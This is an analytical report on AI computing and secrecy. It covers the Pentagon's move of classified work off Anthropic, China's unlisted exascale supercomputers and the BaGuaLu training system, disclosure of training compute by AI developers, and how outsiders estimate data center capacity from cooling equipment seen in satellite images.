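The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving its classified work away from Anthropic. On September 10, 2026, Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved months earlier, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of September. He did not say whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or the amount of computing.

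The final 10 percent of the migration has not been publicly confirmed. Asked on CNBC on November 20 whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a news article reposted by Freedom Bunker. His answer is consistent with a completed migration, but it does not rule out uses he would not count as war activities. In the same interview, he complained that Anthropic barred battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exclusions in the court record.

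Michael also conceded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, whichever company supplied it. He said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. He had led the fight with Anthropic and offered no test results, so his remarks are weak evidence about quality. The migration does show that the military can replace most of its classified AI in about six months without the public seeing how the new models compare with the old one.

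### What the quarrel made public

Anthropic had to explain its technology to a judge to show that it could not sabotage Claude. Many of the details above come from its sworn statements, including who tests the model and what the company can see. The Pentagon had to file the emails and memoranda behind its decision. Neither side would have had much reason to publish any of this without the dispute.

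A supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms has no such incentive to disclose them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on the night of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater." He was angry and led a competitor, and outsiders cannot test his claim without the full contract and access to the system. A lawsuit has since made some contract papers public, and members of Congress have asked about military AI, but the public still knows much less about the suppliers that accepted the terms than about Anthropic.

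Even this litigation revealed little about how soldiers and analysts use the models. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions. The claim that Claude was among the tools comes from a news report, which Freedom Bunker attributes to CNBC.

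The evidence that the U.S. military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, is weaker. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that it did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes an operation that an Anthropic executive raised questions about, but does not name it.

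Neither report shows what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarizing intercepted messages to recommending targets. The Pentagon has not published error rates for either task, and the models that run at Impact Level 7 are not publicly known.

According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, began to deploy Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, around April 2026. Weeks earlier, the president had ordered every agency to stop using the company's products. Anthropic confirms that it gave government partners access to Mythos, but the evidence that the NSA used it comes from press reports.

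### The computing behind the services

A classified AI service may need surprisingly little hardware. Suppose that 100,000 people each have a model process 50,000 tokens a day, counting both questions and answers. With the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from earlier, at two FLOP per parameter per token, the daily total would be:

10^5 × (5 × 10^4) × (2 × 10^11) = 10^21 FLOP

An H100 running at 10 percent of its 16-bit peak on this work would perform about 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP a day, so about 120 chips could handle the load if demand were constant. Real demand is concentrated in working hours, and agents on long tasks use far more tokens. Even at ten times the estimate, the service would need about 1,200 chips, which would fit in a small part of one commercial data center. The companies' announced plans therefore suggest heavier use, much larger models, training, or a mixture of all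 three.

On July 30, 2026, CoreWeave, a company that rents AI chips to leading developers, announced that it would install its cloud platform for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies in data centers accredited as SCIFs, which are secure facilities for classified intelligence. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. The announcement describes planned installations and does not establish that a large classified cluster is already running.

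In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, with construction to begin in 2026. It promised nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this could power about 930,000 of them. In 90 days, they could perform about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly six times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4.

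That figure is an upper limit for classified computing, and the real amount is probably far lower. GovCloud handles unclassified work, many agencies would share the capacity, and Amazon did not break it down by level of secrecy. Amazon opened a classified cloud with NNSA in June 2026, which shows that it can deliver such a system, but it is unclear whether that cloud is part of the expansion. There appears to be no public information on how much of the 1.3 gigawatts exists today.

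Intelligence agencies also have their own computers. In 2021, Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the NSA with high-performance computing as a service, in part for AI. The agency's data center in Utah, which opened in the 2010s, has a reported power supply of 65 megawatts. That is enough power for about 46,000 H100s, slightly more than the number of AI chips in El Capitan. However, the NSA built the site before the H100 existed, and there is no public evidence that it has filled the building with AI chips. It is not publicly known how many AI chips the agency has or whether it has trained its own large language model.

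### Training on classified data

Most public accounts describe agencies running finished models on classified data, rather than training models on it. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defense official, reported that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities. No company or agency appears to have confirmed that such training has taken place.

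A model trained on secret records could learn vocabulary, equipment and methods found nowhere else, but it could also repeat them, as could the nuclear laboratories' shared model. Agencies divide classified information into compartments so that even a person with a high clearance sees only what the job requires. A model trained on several compartments might give one user a fact from another, and nobody has a reliable way to remove a single fact from the weights. An agency can avoid much of this risk by keeping documents in a separate database and letting the model search only those that the user may read.

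### France's announced machine

France has been more open about the existence of its military AI hardware. In 2024 its armed forces ministry chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecom company Orange to build Asgard, a classified supercomputer for military AI at Mont-Valérien, a fortress just outside Paris. The ministry described it as the most powerful classified machine of its kind in Europe. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, is in charge of the machine, which has no internet connection.

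Because the ministry named the builders, people could debate the choice, including the decision to pass over the French company Atos for a group with an American member. The public cannot have such a debate about a cluster whose existence is secret. France could disclose the builders and still keep the machine's tasks, data and models secret.

The comparison with the United States is limited because France commissioned one dedicated machine, which is easy to announce, and had a political reason to advertise its independence from foreign clouds. US agencies rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so they may have no single machine to announce. However, the United States has been similarly open about El Capitan, a supercomputer used for nuclear weapons work, one of its most secret fields.

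## China's unlisted supercomputers and the AI trained on them

From 2021, China left its fastest scientific supercomputers off the TOP500, the voluntary ranking of large computers, but its scientists published papers about calculations they had run on them. France has done almost the opposite with its military supercomputer, announcing the machine but keeping the work on it secret. One of the Chinese papers describes a system for training AI models with trillions of parameters.

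### Two exascale machines

In late October 2021 The Next Platform, a trade publication on supercomputing, reported that two Chinese machines had exceeded one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic, the threshold for an "exascale" computer. Its anonymous, US-based source said both had done so in March 2021 on Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the TOP500 list. Frontier, the first exascale machine on that list, appeared in 2022.

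One machine, known as OceanLight or the new Sunway, belongs to the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi. According to the source, it sustains 1.05 exaflops, peaks at 1.3, and draws 35 megawatts. The other, Tianhe-3, belongs to the center in Tianjin and reportedly has almost the same peak.

China discussed its exascale plans publicly and fell silent only when the full machines were running. State media reported in 2018 that three exascale prototypes were complete, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*. The chief scientist of the national program also gave a talk about the prototypes, which TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* summarizes.

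The evidence for the new Sunway does not depend on the anonymous source. Two months before the article, physicists had posted *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (2021), which describes the machine's processor as six groups of 65 cores, or 390 in all. A later paper, *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), gives the number of processors as 102,400 and the 64-bit peak of each as 13.824 trillion FLOP/s. Together they make:

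102,400 × (13.824 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

This is 1.4 exaflops, slightly more than the source's figure. Soon after the first reports, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* discussed a doubt about whether the speeds were for 64-bit numbers. The 1.4 exaflop figure eases that doubt because it shows the hardware is capable of an exaflop at that precision. The Linpack score itself still comes only from the anonymous source, though a score of 80 percent of peak is credible.

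The papers also contain errors. *PWDFT-SW* (2024), for example, reports that a program called UniQ ran on 399,360 nodes of the new Sunway, nearly four times as many as the machine has. Each node has 390 cores, so 1,024 nodes have exactly 399,360 cores, and the paper probably mistook cores for nodes.

Less is publicly known about Tianhe-3. Chinese teams submitted results from both machines for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for scientific computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China May Have Unmatched Supercomputer Abilities, Third Exascale Machine Apparently Online*. But the Linpack claim for Tianhe-3 comes from a source of The Next Platform, which had no power figure for the machine. The same source described a Chinese program to build a 20-exaflop machine by 2025, but nothing close to that speed has appeared on the TOP500.

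Outsiders knew of the new Sunway almost from the start, but they know only part of its work. The Next Platform called the published applications a "cherry-picked set," and those applications don't reveal what the Wuxi center runs without publishing.

### Explanations for the silence

Most observers think China leaves supercomputers off the TOP500 list because of US export restrictions. The US Entity List names foreign organizations that American firms may not supply without a license. *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022), an interview with a US supercomputing specialist, reports that the United States added four Chinese supercomputing institutions in 2015, the manufacturer Sugon and others in 2019, and another group in April 2021. That last group included Phytium, which designs Tianhe-3's processors. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese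 researchers told him they were not permitted to submit results. According to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, he says the aim was to avoid American attention.

The April 2021 restrictions are unlikely to be the whole reason for the silence about the Linpack runs, which took place a month earlier. When a contact at a Chinese facility first told The Next Platform about the runs that April, the contact was already unhappy that the engineers would get no international recognition. The publication inferred that the decision to stay quiet came early, perhaps before the runs. However, the restrictions of 2015 and 2019 had already given Chinese centers a reason for caution.

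Rivalry may also have played a part. In 2021 China had reason to expect that Frontier would soon take first place, so a Chinese machine might have held it for only months. Some specialists consulted by The Next Platform suggested that China wanted to devalue a ranking the United States was about to dominate. The Chinese government has not confirmed any of this. A supercomputing center at the University of Illinois also boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform (2025).

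LineShine, a Shenzhen machine that entered the list at number one in June 2026, offers a partial test. If China feared sanctions, it should be more willing to publicize a machine that does not need American parts, and LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors. The rivalry explanation also fits, since LineShine beat El Capitan by more than 20 percent. But one omission favors the sanctions explanation. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are not stated, and US officials would most want those facts when drafting new controls. China otherwise welcomed the attention, and Shenzhen Government Online shows the chief designer, Lu Yutong, collecting the award in Hamburg.

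### BaGuaLu

*BaGuaLu: Targeting Brain Scale Pretrained Models with over 37 Million Cores* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest published case of very large AI models on an unlisted state machine. The team presented it that April at PPoPP, a parallel programming conference. The BaGuaLu software trains models on the new Sunway. It used over 37 million cores, or about 96,000 processors with 390 cores each, which is nearly the whole machine.

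The models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. BaGuaLu places different experts on different processors and sends each token over the network to the processors that hold its experts. Every processor also keeps a copy of the parts that all tokens use. The processors train on different pieces of text, then average their updates to these shared parts. The team tuned the calculations to the Sunway chip and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

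They used this system to train a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at just over one exaflop, about 19 percent of the processors' 16-bit peak. They also reported that the machine could train a model with 174 trillion parameters, comparable to the number of synapses in a human brain.

These counts reflect the machine's memory more than the models' abilities. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight itself and the running totals used to adjust it. A model of 174 trillion parameters would therefore need about 2.8 million gigabytes. *New Sunway*, a specification sheet on Lockwood's site, lists 96 gigabytes for each processor, so 96,000 processors have 9.2 million gigabytes, easily enough for the model. Whether the model learns anything useful depends on how much text it is trained on, but the paper's main claims are about size and speed.

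At one exaflop, the machine would perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That was a large amount in 2022, about 25 times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 two years earlier. It is nearly the same as the 90-day estimate for Venado at Los Alamos, and about 1/64 of the estimate for training Grok 4.

Suppose that the 14.5-trillion-parameter model used one percent of its parameters for each token (an invented share). Training it on 10 trillion tokens would then take:

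6 × (1.45 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The new Sunway could do that in about 100 days. But each expert would process, on average, only 100 billion tokens, or one percent of the total, so most of the model would be trained on far less text than the full amount. A run of a few hours is enough to measure speed, but it would leave the model's weights close to their random starting values.

Training a model with a huge number of parameters did not require a supercomputer. In 2021, Alibaba researchers trained a 10-trillion-parameter model in ten days on 512 GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use. The model had more than fifty times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used less training compute, since even 512 H100s, a later GPU, would have performed less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

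The successor system has moved to GPUs and smaller models. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports 2.012 exaflops on 12,288 GPUs, twice the speed of the original. One of its test models has 423 billion parameters and uses 30 billion of them per token. This model is about one thirty-fourth the size of the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, but at two exaflops the system could train it on 10 trillion tokens in about ten days. The reported speed is 164 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. If the largest run reached the average efficiency of 32.9 percent, each chip has a peak of about 500 trillion FLOP/s, half that of an H100.

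### The record in 2026

LineShine surprised many people in June 2026, though evidence of it had already been published. The August 2025 flame simulation paper that gave the new Sunway's size also reported tests on an "LS pilot system" of 256 nodes with two LX2 processors each. LineShine has more than 20,000 nodes, also with two LX2 processors each.

OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were still missing from the November list by TOP500 (2026). At its reported 1.05 exaflops, OceanLight would have ranked fourth.

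Even LineShine is small by the standards of commercial AI. Dongarra gives its 16-bit peak as 11 exaflops, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) quotes experts who thought the result might reflect China's wish to show self-sufficiency more than its place in the AI race. The table applies the earlier assumption of 40 percent of peak to each machine. The figure for Colossus 2, the xAI cluster in Memphis, is based on an estimate by Epoch AI.

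| Machine | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | about 5,700 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| LineShine | about 11,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| El Capitan | about 44,000 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1,112,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 |

BaGuaLu achieved less than half the assumed efficiency, so the figure for the new Sunway is a high estimate. LineShine would take more than three years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training required.

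China's largest AI clusters are more likely to belong to companies, and outsiders know less about them than about American ones. Epoch AI's register lists 96 data centers, but its overview highlights sites in the United States and Malaysia and mentions none in China. Pilz and colleagues attributed about 15 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in their 2025 dataset to China and about 75 percent to the United States. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's capacity, so China's actual share could be quite different. Neither source rules out a large undocumented site in China.

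Some state-backed computing is quite visible, however. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, uses public sources to describe the city's computing centers and its projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people.

### The military complex near Beijing

One American analyst has suggested that China may be hiding a much larger AGI project at a military complex under construction about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. In January 2025 the Financial Times, citing US intelligence officials, reported that the complex could become the world's largest military command center, about ten times the size of the Pentagon. Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, told the newspaper that the deep excavations and tunnels were for bunkers to protect China's leaders in a nuclear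 war. Al Jazeera's *مدينة عسكرية قرب بكين.. صور ترصد توسع مجمع قيادي صيني ضخم* (2026) recounts that report and compares satellite images from 2023 to 2026, which show concrete buildings replacing villages and fields.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues that the complex could also hide a data center. He notes that the site is vast and partly underground, and that a command center gives China a reason to keep people away. A nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that training works best when the chips are close together, which favors one large campus. He acknowledges that his own non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

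This evidence shows that a data center could fit on the Beijing site, which is true of many large sites. Webster also overstates the site's spare room when he compares it with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana. He gives the campus as 92 acres, but that matches the 4 million square feet of floor area Meta announced for the buildings. The campus's land covers more than 2,000 acres, so the Beijing site, at about 1,500 acres, is smaller.

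Land is rarely the hardest thing to find. To match the training compute of Grok 4 in 90 days, a cluster would need about 160,000 H100s and 225 megawatts, more than five times LineShine's power draw. Less efficient Chinese chips would need more power. Good evidence for Webster's idea would include a power supply of several hundred megawatts, with cooling to match. A substation alone would be weak evidence, because a bunker also needs electricity and cooling.

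Purchasing records could also help. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analyzed several hundred tenders from the Chinese military's procurement network, according to a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2025). Reuters itself found notices and patents that showed demand for Huawei's AI chips among military-affiliated bodies, but could not verify all of Cheung's tenders. Such documents show that the military wants AI hardware, but to support the claim about Beijing, they would have to show a very large order and connect it to the site. Testimony from someone who had worked there, or internal documents that independent reporters could authenticate, would be stronger evidence.

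Webster writes that a covert program would conceal its evidence. That is a reasonable warning against complacency, but it applies equally to every closed military site in China and gives no reason to suspect this one. The state's desire for AGI does not single out this site either. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces that goal through published national and provincial plans, so the state is pursuing AGI at least partly in the open.

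The claim is speculation on present evidence, and a command center better explains the site. That center may well use AI. By the earlier estimate, about 120 H100s could run a trained model for 100,000 people, and a cluster of that size would be hard to distinguish from a bunker's other electronics.

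## What AI companies disclose about their clusters and training runs

The largest American AI clusters are much easier to find than anything that might lie under the Beijing complex. Epoch AI publishes their locations, owners and estimated sizes. Outsiders mostly don't know which model a company trained at which site, for how long, or with how much computation.

A full account of a model would give four facts: its training compute, the cluster used, the length of the training run, and the amount of hardware that now runs the model for users. Readers can estimate the training compute either from the chips (their type and number) and the length of the run, using the earlier formula, or from the number of parameters and tokens. To keep the training compute secret, a company must therefore withhold at least one number from each pair. The amount of inference hardware can't be worked out from the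 other three facts, because it varies with demand.

### From open papers to the GPT-4 report

Developers used to publish most of these numbers. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the paper's own total of 3.14 × 10^23. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, then its largest language model, also gave the number of chips, 6,144.

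OpenAI stopped disclosing the size, hardware and training compute of its flagship models with the GPT-4 report of March 2023, citing competition and safety. Later that year, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researcher Rishi Bommasani said that developers in general were becoming less transparent, and gave OpenAI as his example.

Other companies also became less open, but unevenly. In 2024 Meta still reported that training its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s. A year later, it released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Google published a report on Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers asked about its public commitments to release such documents.

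### Scores on computing

An annual index gives the best comparison of what companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Nine concern computing: the compute used in the final training run, the compute used in the whole project including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, its supplier, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the developer divides computing among its teams. Each company could dispute its scores.

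| Developer | Model | Points out of 9 | What earned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | supplier |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 | supplier |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 | supplier, and probably carbon emissions |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 4 | supplier, hardware, length of run, division among teams |

Nine companies scored at least one point and nine named their supplier, so Google and xAI must have earned their single points for naming theirs. Naming a supplier does not identify a cluster, since a company like Google has many clusters.

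None of the six published its training compute. DeepSeek came closest, because it disclosed its hardware and the length of its run, which are enough to estimate it. Wan and colleagues found no company that gives detailed statistics on the fourth fact, how much people use its flagship model.

A company that scores low on computing can still be open about other subjects. Anthropic, for example, got full marks for publishing its rules for users and for the model's behavior. The index covers five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five finished in the middle overall. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

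Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, earned all nine points on computing. IBM said its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, of which the final pretraining run accounted for only $2 million. A company that published the compute for only its final run could therefore leave out much of the work behind a model. IBM's example is of limited use for understanding the leading laboratories, because its model is small and the developers that disclose least tend to be those whose models have the highest estimated training compute.

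In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score across all 100 questions was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop is due to a harder test, since the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent.

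The scores may even overstate how much some companies disclose. If a contract forbids a developer to disclose a fact, the researchers generally award the point as long as the developer is clear about the contract.

### Two models of 2026

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Its long safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a section on data and training that describes the method in general terms but does not give the training compute, cluster or duration. EU law also requires a public summary of the training data. In the *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI ticked the highest of three ranges for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens." That range has no upper limit, and total training compute cannot be estimated from it without a parameter count.

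Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, posted a similar number on X. The article describes his figure as a number of server racks, which is almost certainly a mistake. Racks of the kind Huang named hold 72 GPUs each, so 100,000 of them would contain 7.2 million GPUs, many times more than any known cluster.

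Without the length of the run, the number of chips leaves a wide range. Suppose that OpenAI used 100,000 chips, each about twice as fast as an H100, at 40 percent of their peak:

- 30 days would give about 2 × 10^26 FLOP
- 90 days would give about 6 × 10^26 FLOP
- 180 days would give about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. This falls inside the range, so it is unclear from the remarks whether Astra took more compute than even Grok 4. OpenAI may also have used the full number of chips for only part of the run. There appears to be no published estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released in 2026.

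OpenAI has disclosed a little more about its suppliers. It named Microsoft's Azure data centers and three types of NVIDIA chip as the basis of its training infrastructure for GPT-5.2, an earlier model. The passage, which Wccftech quotes, doesn't include quantities or a specific site.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek withholds different facts. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that the larger of its two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and learned from 33 trillion tokens. The training compute follows directly:

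6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

About 3,100 H100s could do that in 90 days. Venado, the Los Alamos machine, would take a little under four months. The total excludes the later stages of training, in which DeepSeek built separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

However, DeepSeek seems to have become less open about its machines since R1, the earlier model for which it earned its four points. The V4 report does not explicitly state which hardware the company used for pretraining, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a commentary by zerofuturetech. Zerofuturetech assumes the company used NVIDIA chips because the software for them is more mature, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess. US export controls may explain the silence, as they probably do for China's supercomputing centers.

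DeepSeek could not supply the fourth fact even if it wanted to, because it has released the weights of both V4 models. Anyone with enough hardware can run them without telling the company.

### The largest private clusters

Epoch AI's pages differ on which AI data center is the largest because they use two measures, electrical power and computing capacity. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is first by power in the newest available ranking, from a register that Epoch AI last updated on November 23, 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis is first by computing capacity.

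| Site | Owner | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These are estimates by Epoch AI, and the power figures exclude cooling and other equipment, which add 20 to 50 percent. xAI's Colossus 2 gets almost 50 percent more computing per megawatt than Amazon's New Carlisle, probably because xAI mainly buys NVIDIA chips while Amazon installs its own Trainium chips.

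A Google site at Pryor, Oklahoma, ranks fifth in computing power, with 637,000 H100-equivalents. The ranking may change, because the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The largest Chinese sites on record are far smaller than Colossus 2, though still much larger than the country's scientific machines. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or seven times the capacity of LineShine.

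One training run may need only part of such a site. The 100,000 chips Brockman mentioned would equal roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the capacity at Abilene. OpenAI could have used the rest for experiments, other models or serving customers.

The company that uses a data center may also not own it. AI developers rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that the arrangement for a particular data center is "sometimes secret," which can hide who uses the site.

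### How companies keep building projects quiet

A data center is easiest to hide before construction starts. Its developer needs land, electricity, water and often a tax break, so it has to negotiate with local officials. The developer may first ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement, and it can file its applications through a subsidiary whose name residents won't recognize. The project then goes by a code name in public.

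In the mid-2000s, Google bought land in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, through a subsidiary called Design LLC. People in the city knew the development as Project 02. In June 2006 the New York Times reported that the city manager and the city attorney would not discuss it because they had signed confidentiality agreements with Google. By then the local press had already named the company.

The secrecy in The Dalles lasted long after the buildings went up. In 2021, The Oregonian asked for Google's water use, and the city went to court to withhold the figures as a trade secret. It gave up in December 2022 and released them, showing that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The site is older than today's AI clusters, but residents near any large data center want this kind of information.

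Confidentiality agreements have since become common, at least in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In 2025, researchers at the University of Mary Washington examined 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers and found agreements in 25. The count covers data centers of every kind, and practice in other states could be quite different.

Such an agreement does hide a project from competitors for a while, because satellite images cannot reveal a building before construction starts. Residents also have the best chance of changing or stopping the project during those months, since the council has usually voted by the time the cooling units are visible from above.

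### The reasons for withholding

OpenAI cited competition as a reason for secrecy in 2023, and Wan and colleagues suggest that companies now see their huge investments in computing as an advantage worth protecting. Competition is a poor reason to hide the size of a working cluster, because rivals can read Epoch AI's estimates, and many of them buy chips from NVIDIA, whose chief executive announced Astra's chip count.

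Competition is a better reason to withhold parameters, tokens and the length of a run. A rival who knew these for Astra could work out how efficiently OpenAI trains its models and roughly what each answer costs to produce, which satellite images don't reveal. Training efficiency is valuable. *DeepSeek-V4* puts its larger model three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests, though the model was pretrained with about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. DeepSeek ran that comparison itself, so it may understate the gap. The company also gives up less than OpenAI would by publishing a parameter count, since anyone who downloads its model's weights can count the parameters.

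Secrecy during a land purchase has a simpler commercial reason, since sellers raise their prices when they learn that the buyer is Google. That reason no longer applies after the sale, so it cannot explain why a city would still be defending a company's water figures in court fifteen years later.

Theft is a more serious worry, because anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets the product of the whole training run. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information. Yet both companies and six others in the index describe how they protect their weights from theft. The Astra system card also mentions encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), tighter access controls and stricter isolation. A thief would learn more from those descriptions than from the training run's FLOP count. The location of the weights is more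 sensitive, since a spy could use it to work out which of many buildings to target.

Physical attack is also a reasonable concern for sites that cost billions of dollars, but an attacker can already find the largest ones on a public map. 404 Media describes how Epoch AI followed the construction of Colossus 2, including the gas turbines that xAI installed across the state line in Mississippi. Once a site is built, hiding its owner's name or water use adds little protection. Keeping floor plans, network routes and guard arrangements secret protects it more, and a company can do that while still publishing how much compute it used to train a model and how long the run took.

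## Finding clusters from outside and the limits of hiding one

Computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and a large AI data center needs rows of outdoor equipment to get rid of it. That equipment is the main reason outsiders can map sites like Colossus 2 without their owners' help. It also roughly limits how large a training run a government or company could hide.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

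Epoch AI usually gets its first lead on a data center from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, according to its *Methodology*. The lead may name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites near a Meta data center they were studying in New Albany, Ohio.

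A data center looks much like a warehouse from above, so the researchers look for three features together: cooling units (boxes with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building), rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs a local air quality permit, and the application may include the number and size of the generators, blueprints and the owner's name. Total generator capacity is often a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak power.

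The next step is to count the cooling units. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the heat a unit can remove depends on its size and its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, a satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gives the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies:

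144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than one percent. To get from cooling to the power of the computers, Epoch AI uses this formula:

power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. For companies like Google, Epoch AI assumes that a whole site needs at most 1.2 times the power its computers use. The Omaha building's computers would therefore draw between 175 and 210 megawatts at full load.

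A second formula turns power into chips:

number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server, such as memory and ordinary processors. IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. The estimate depends on the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. If the owner hasn't named the chip, Epoch AI assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

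Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computer power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of it. The model is probably less accurate than those results suggest, since the researchers had adjusted it using the same figures. Based on manufacturers' specifications, errors could be as large as a factor of two.

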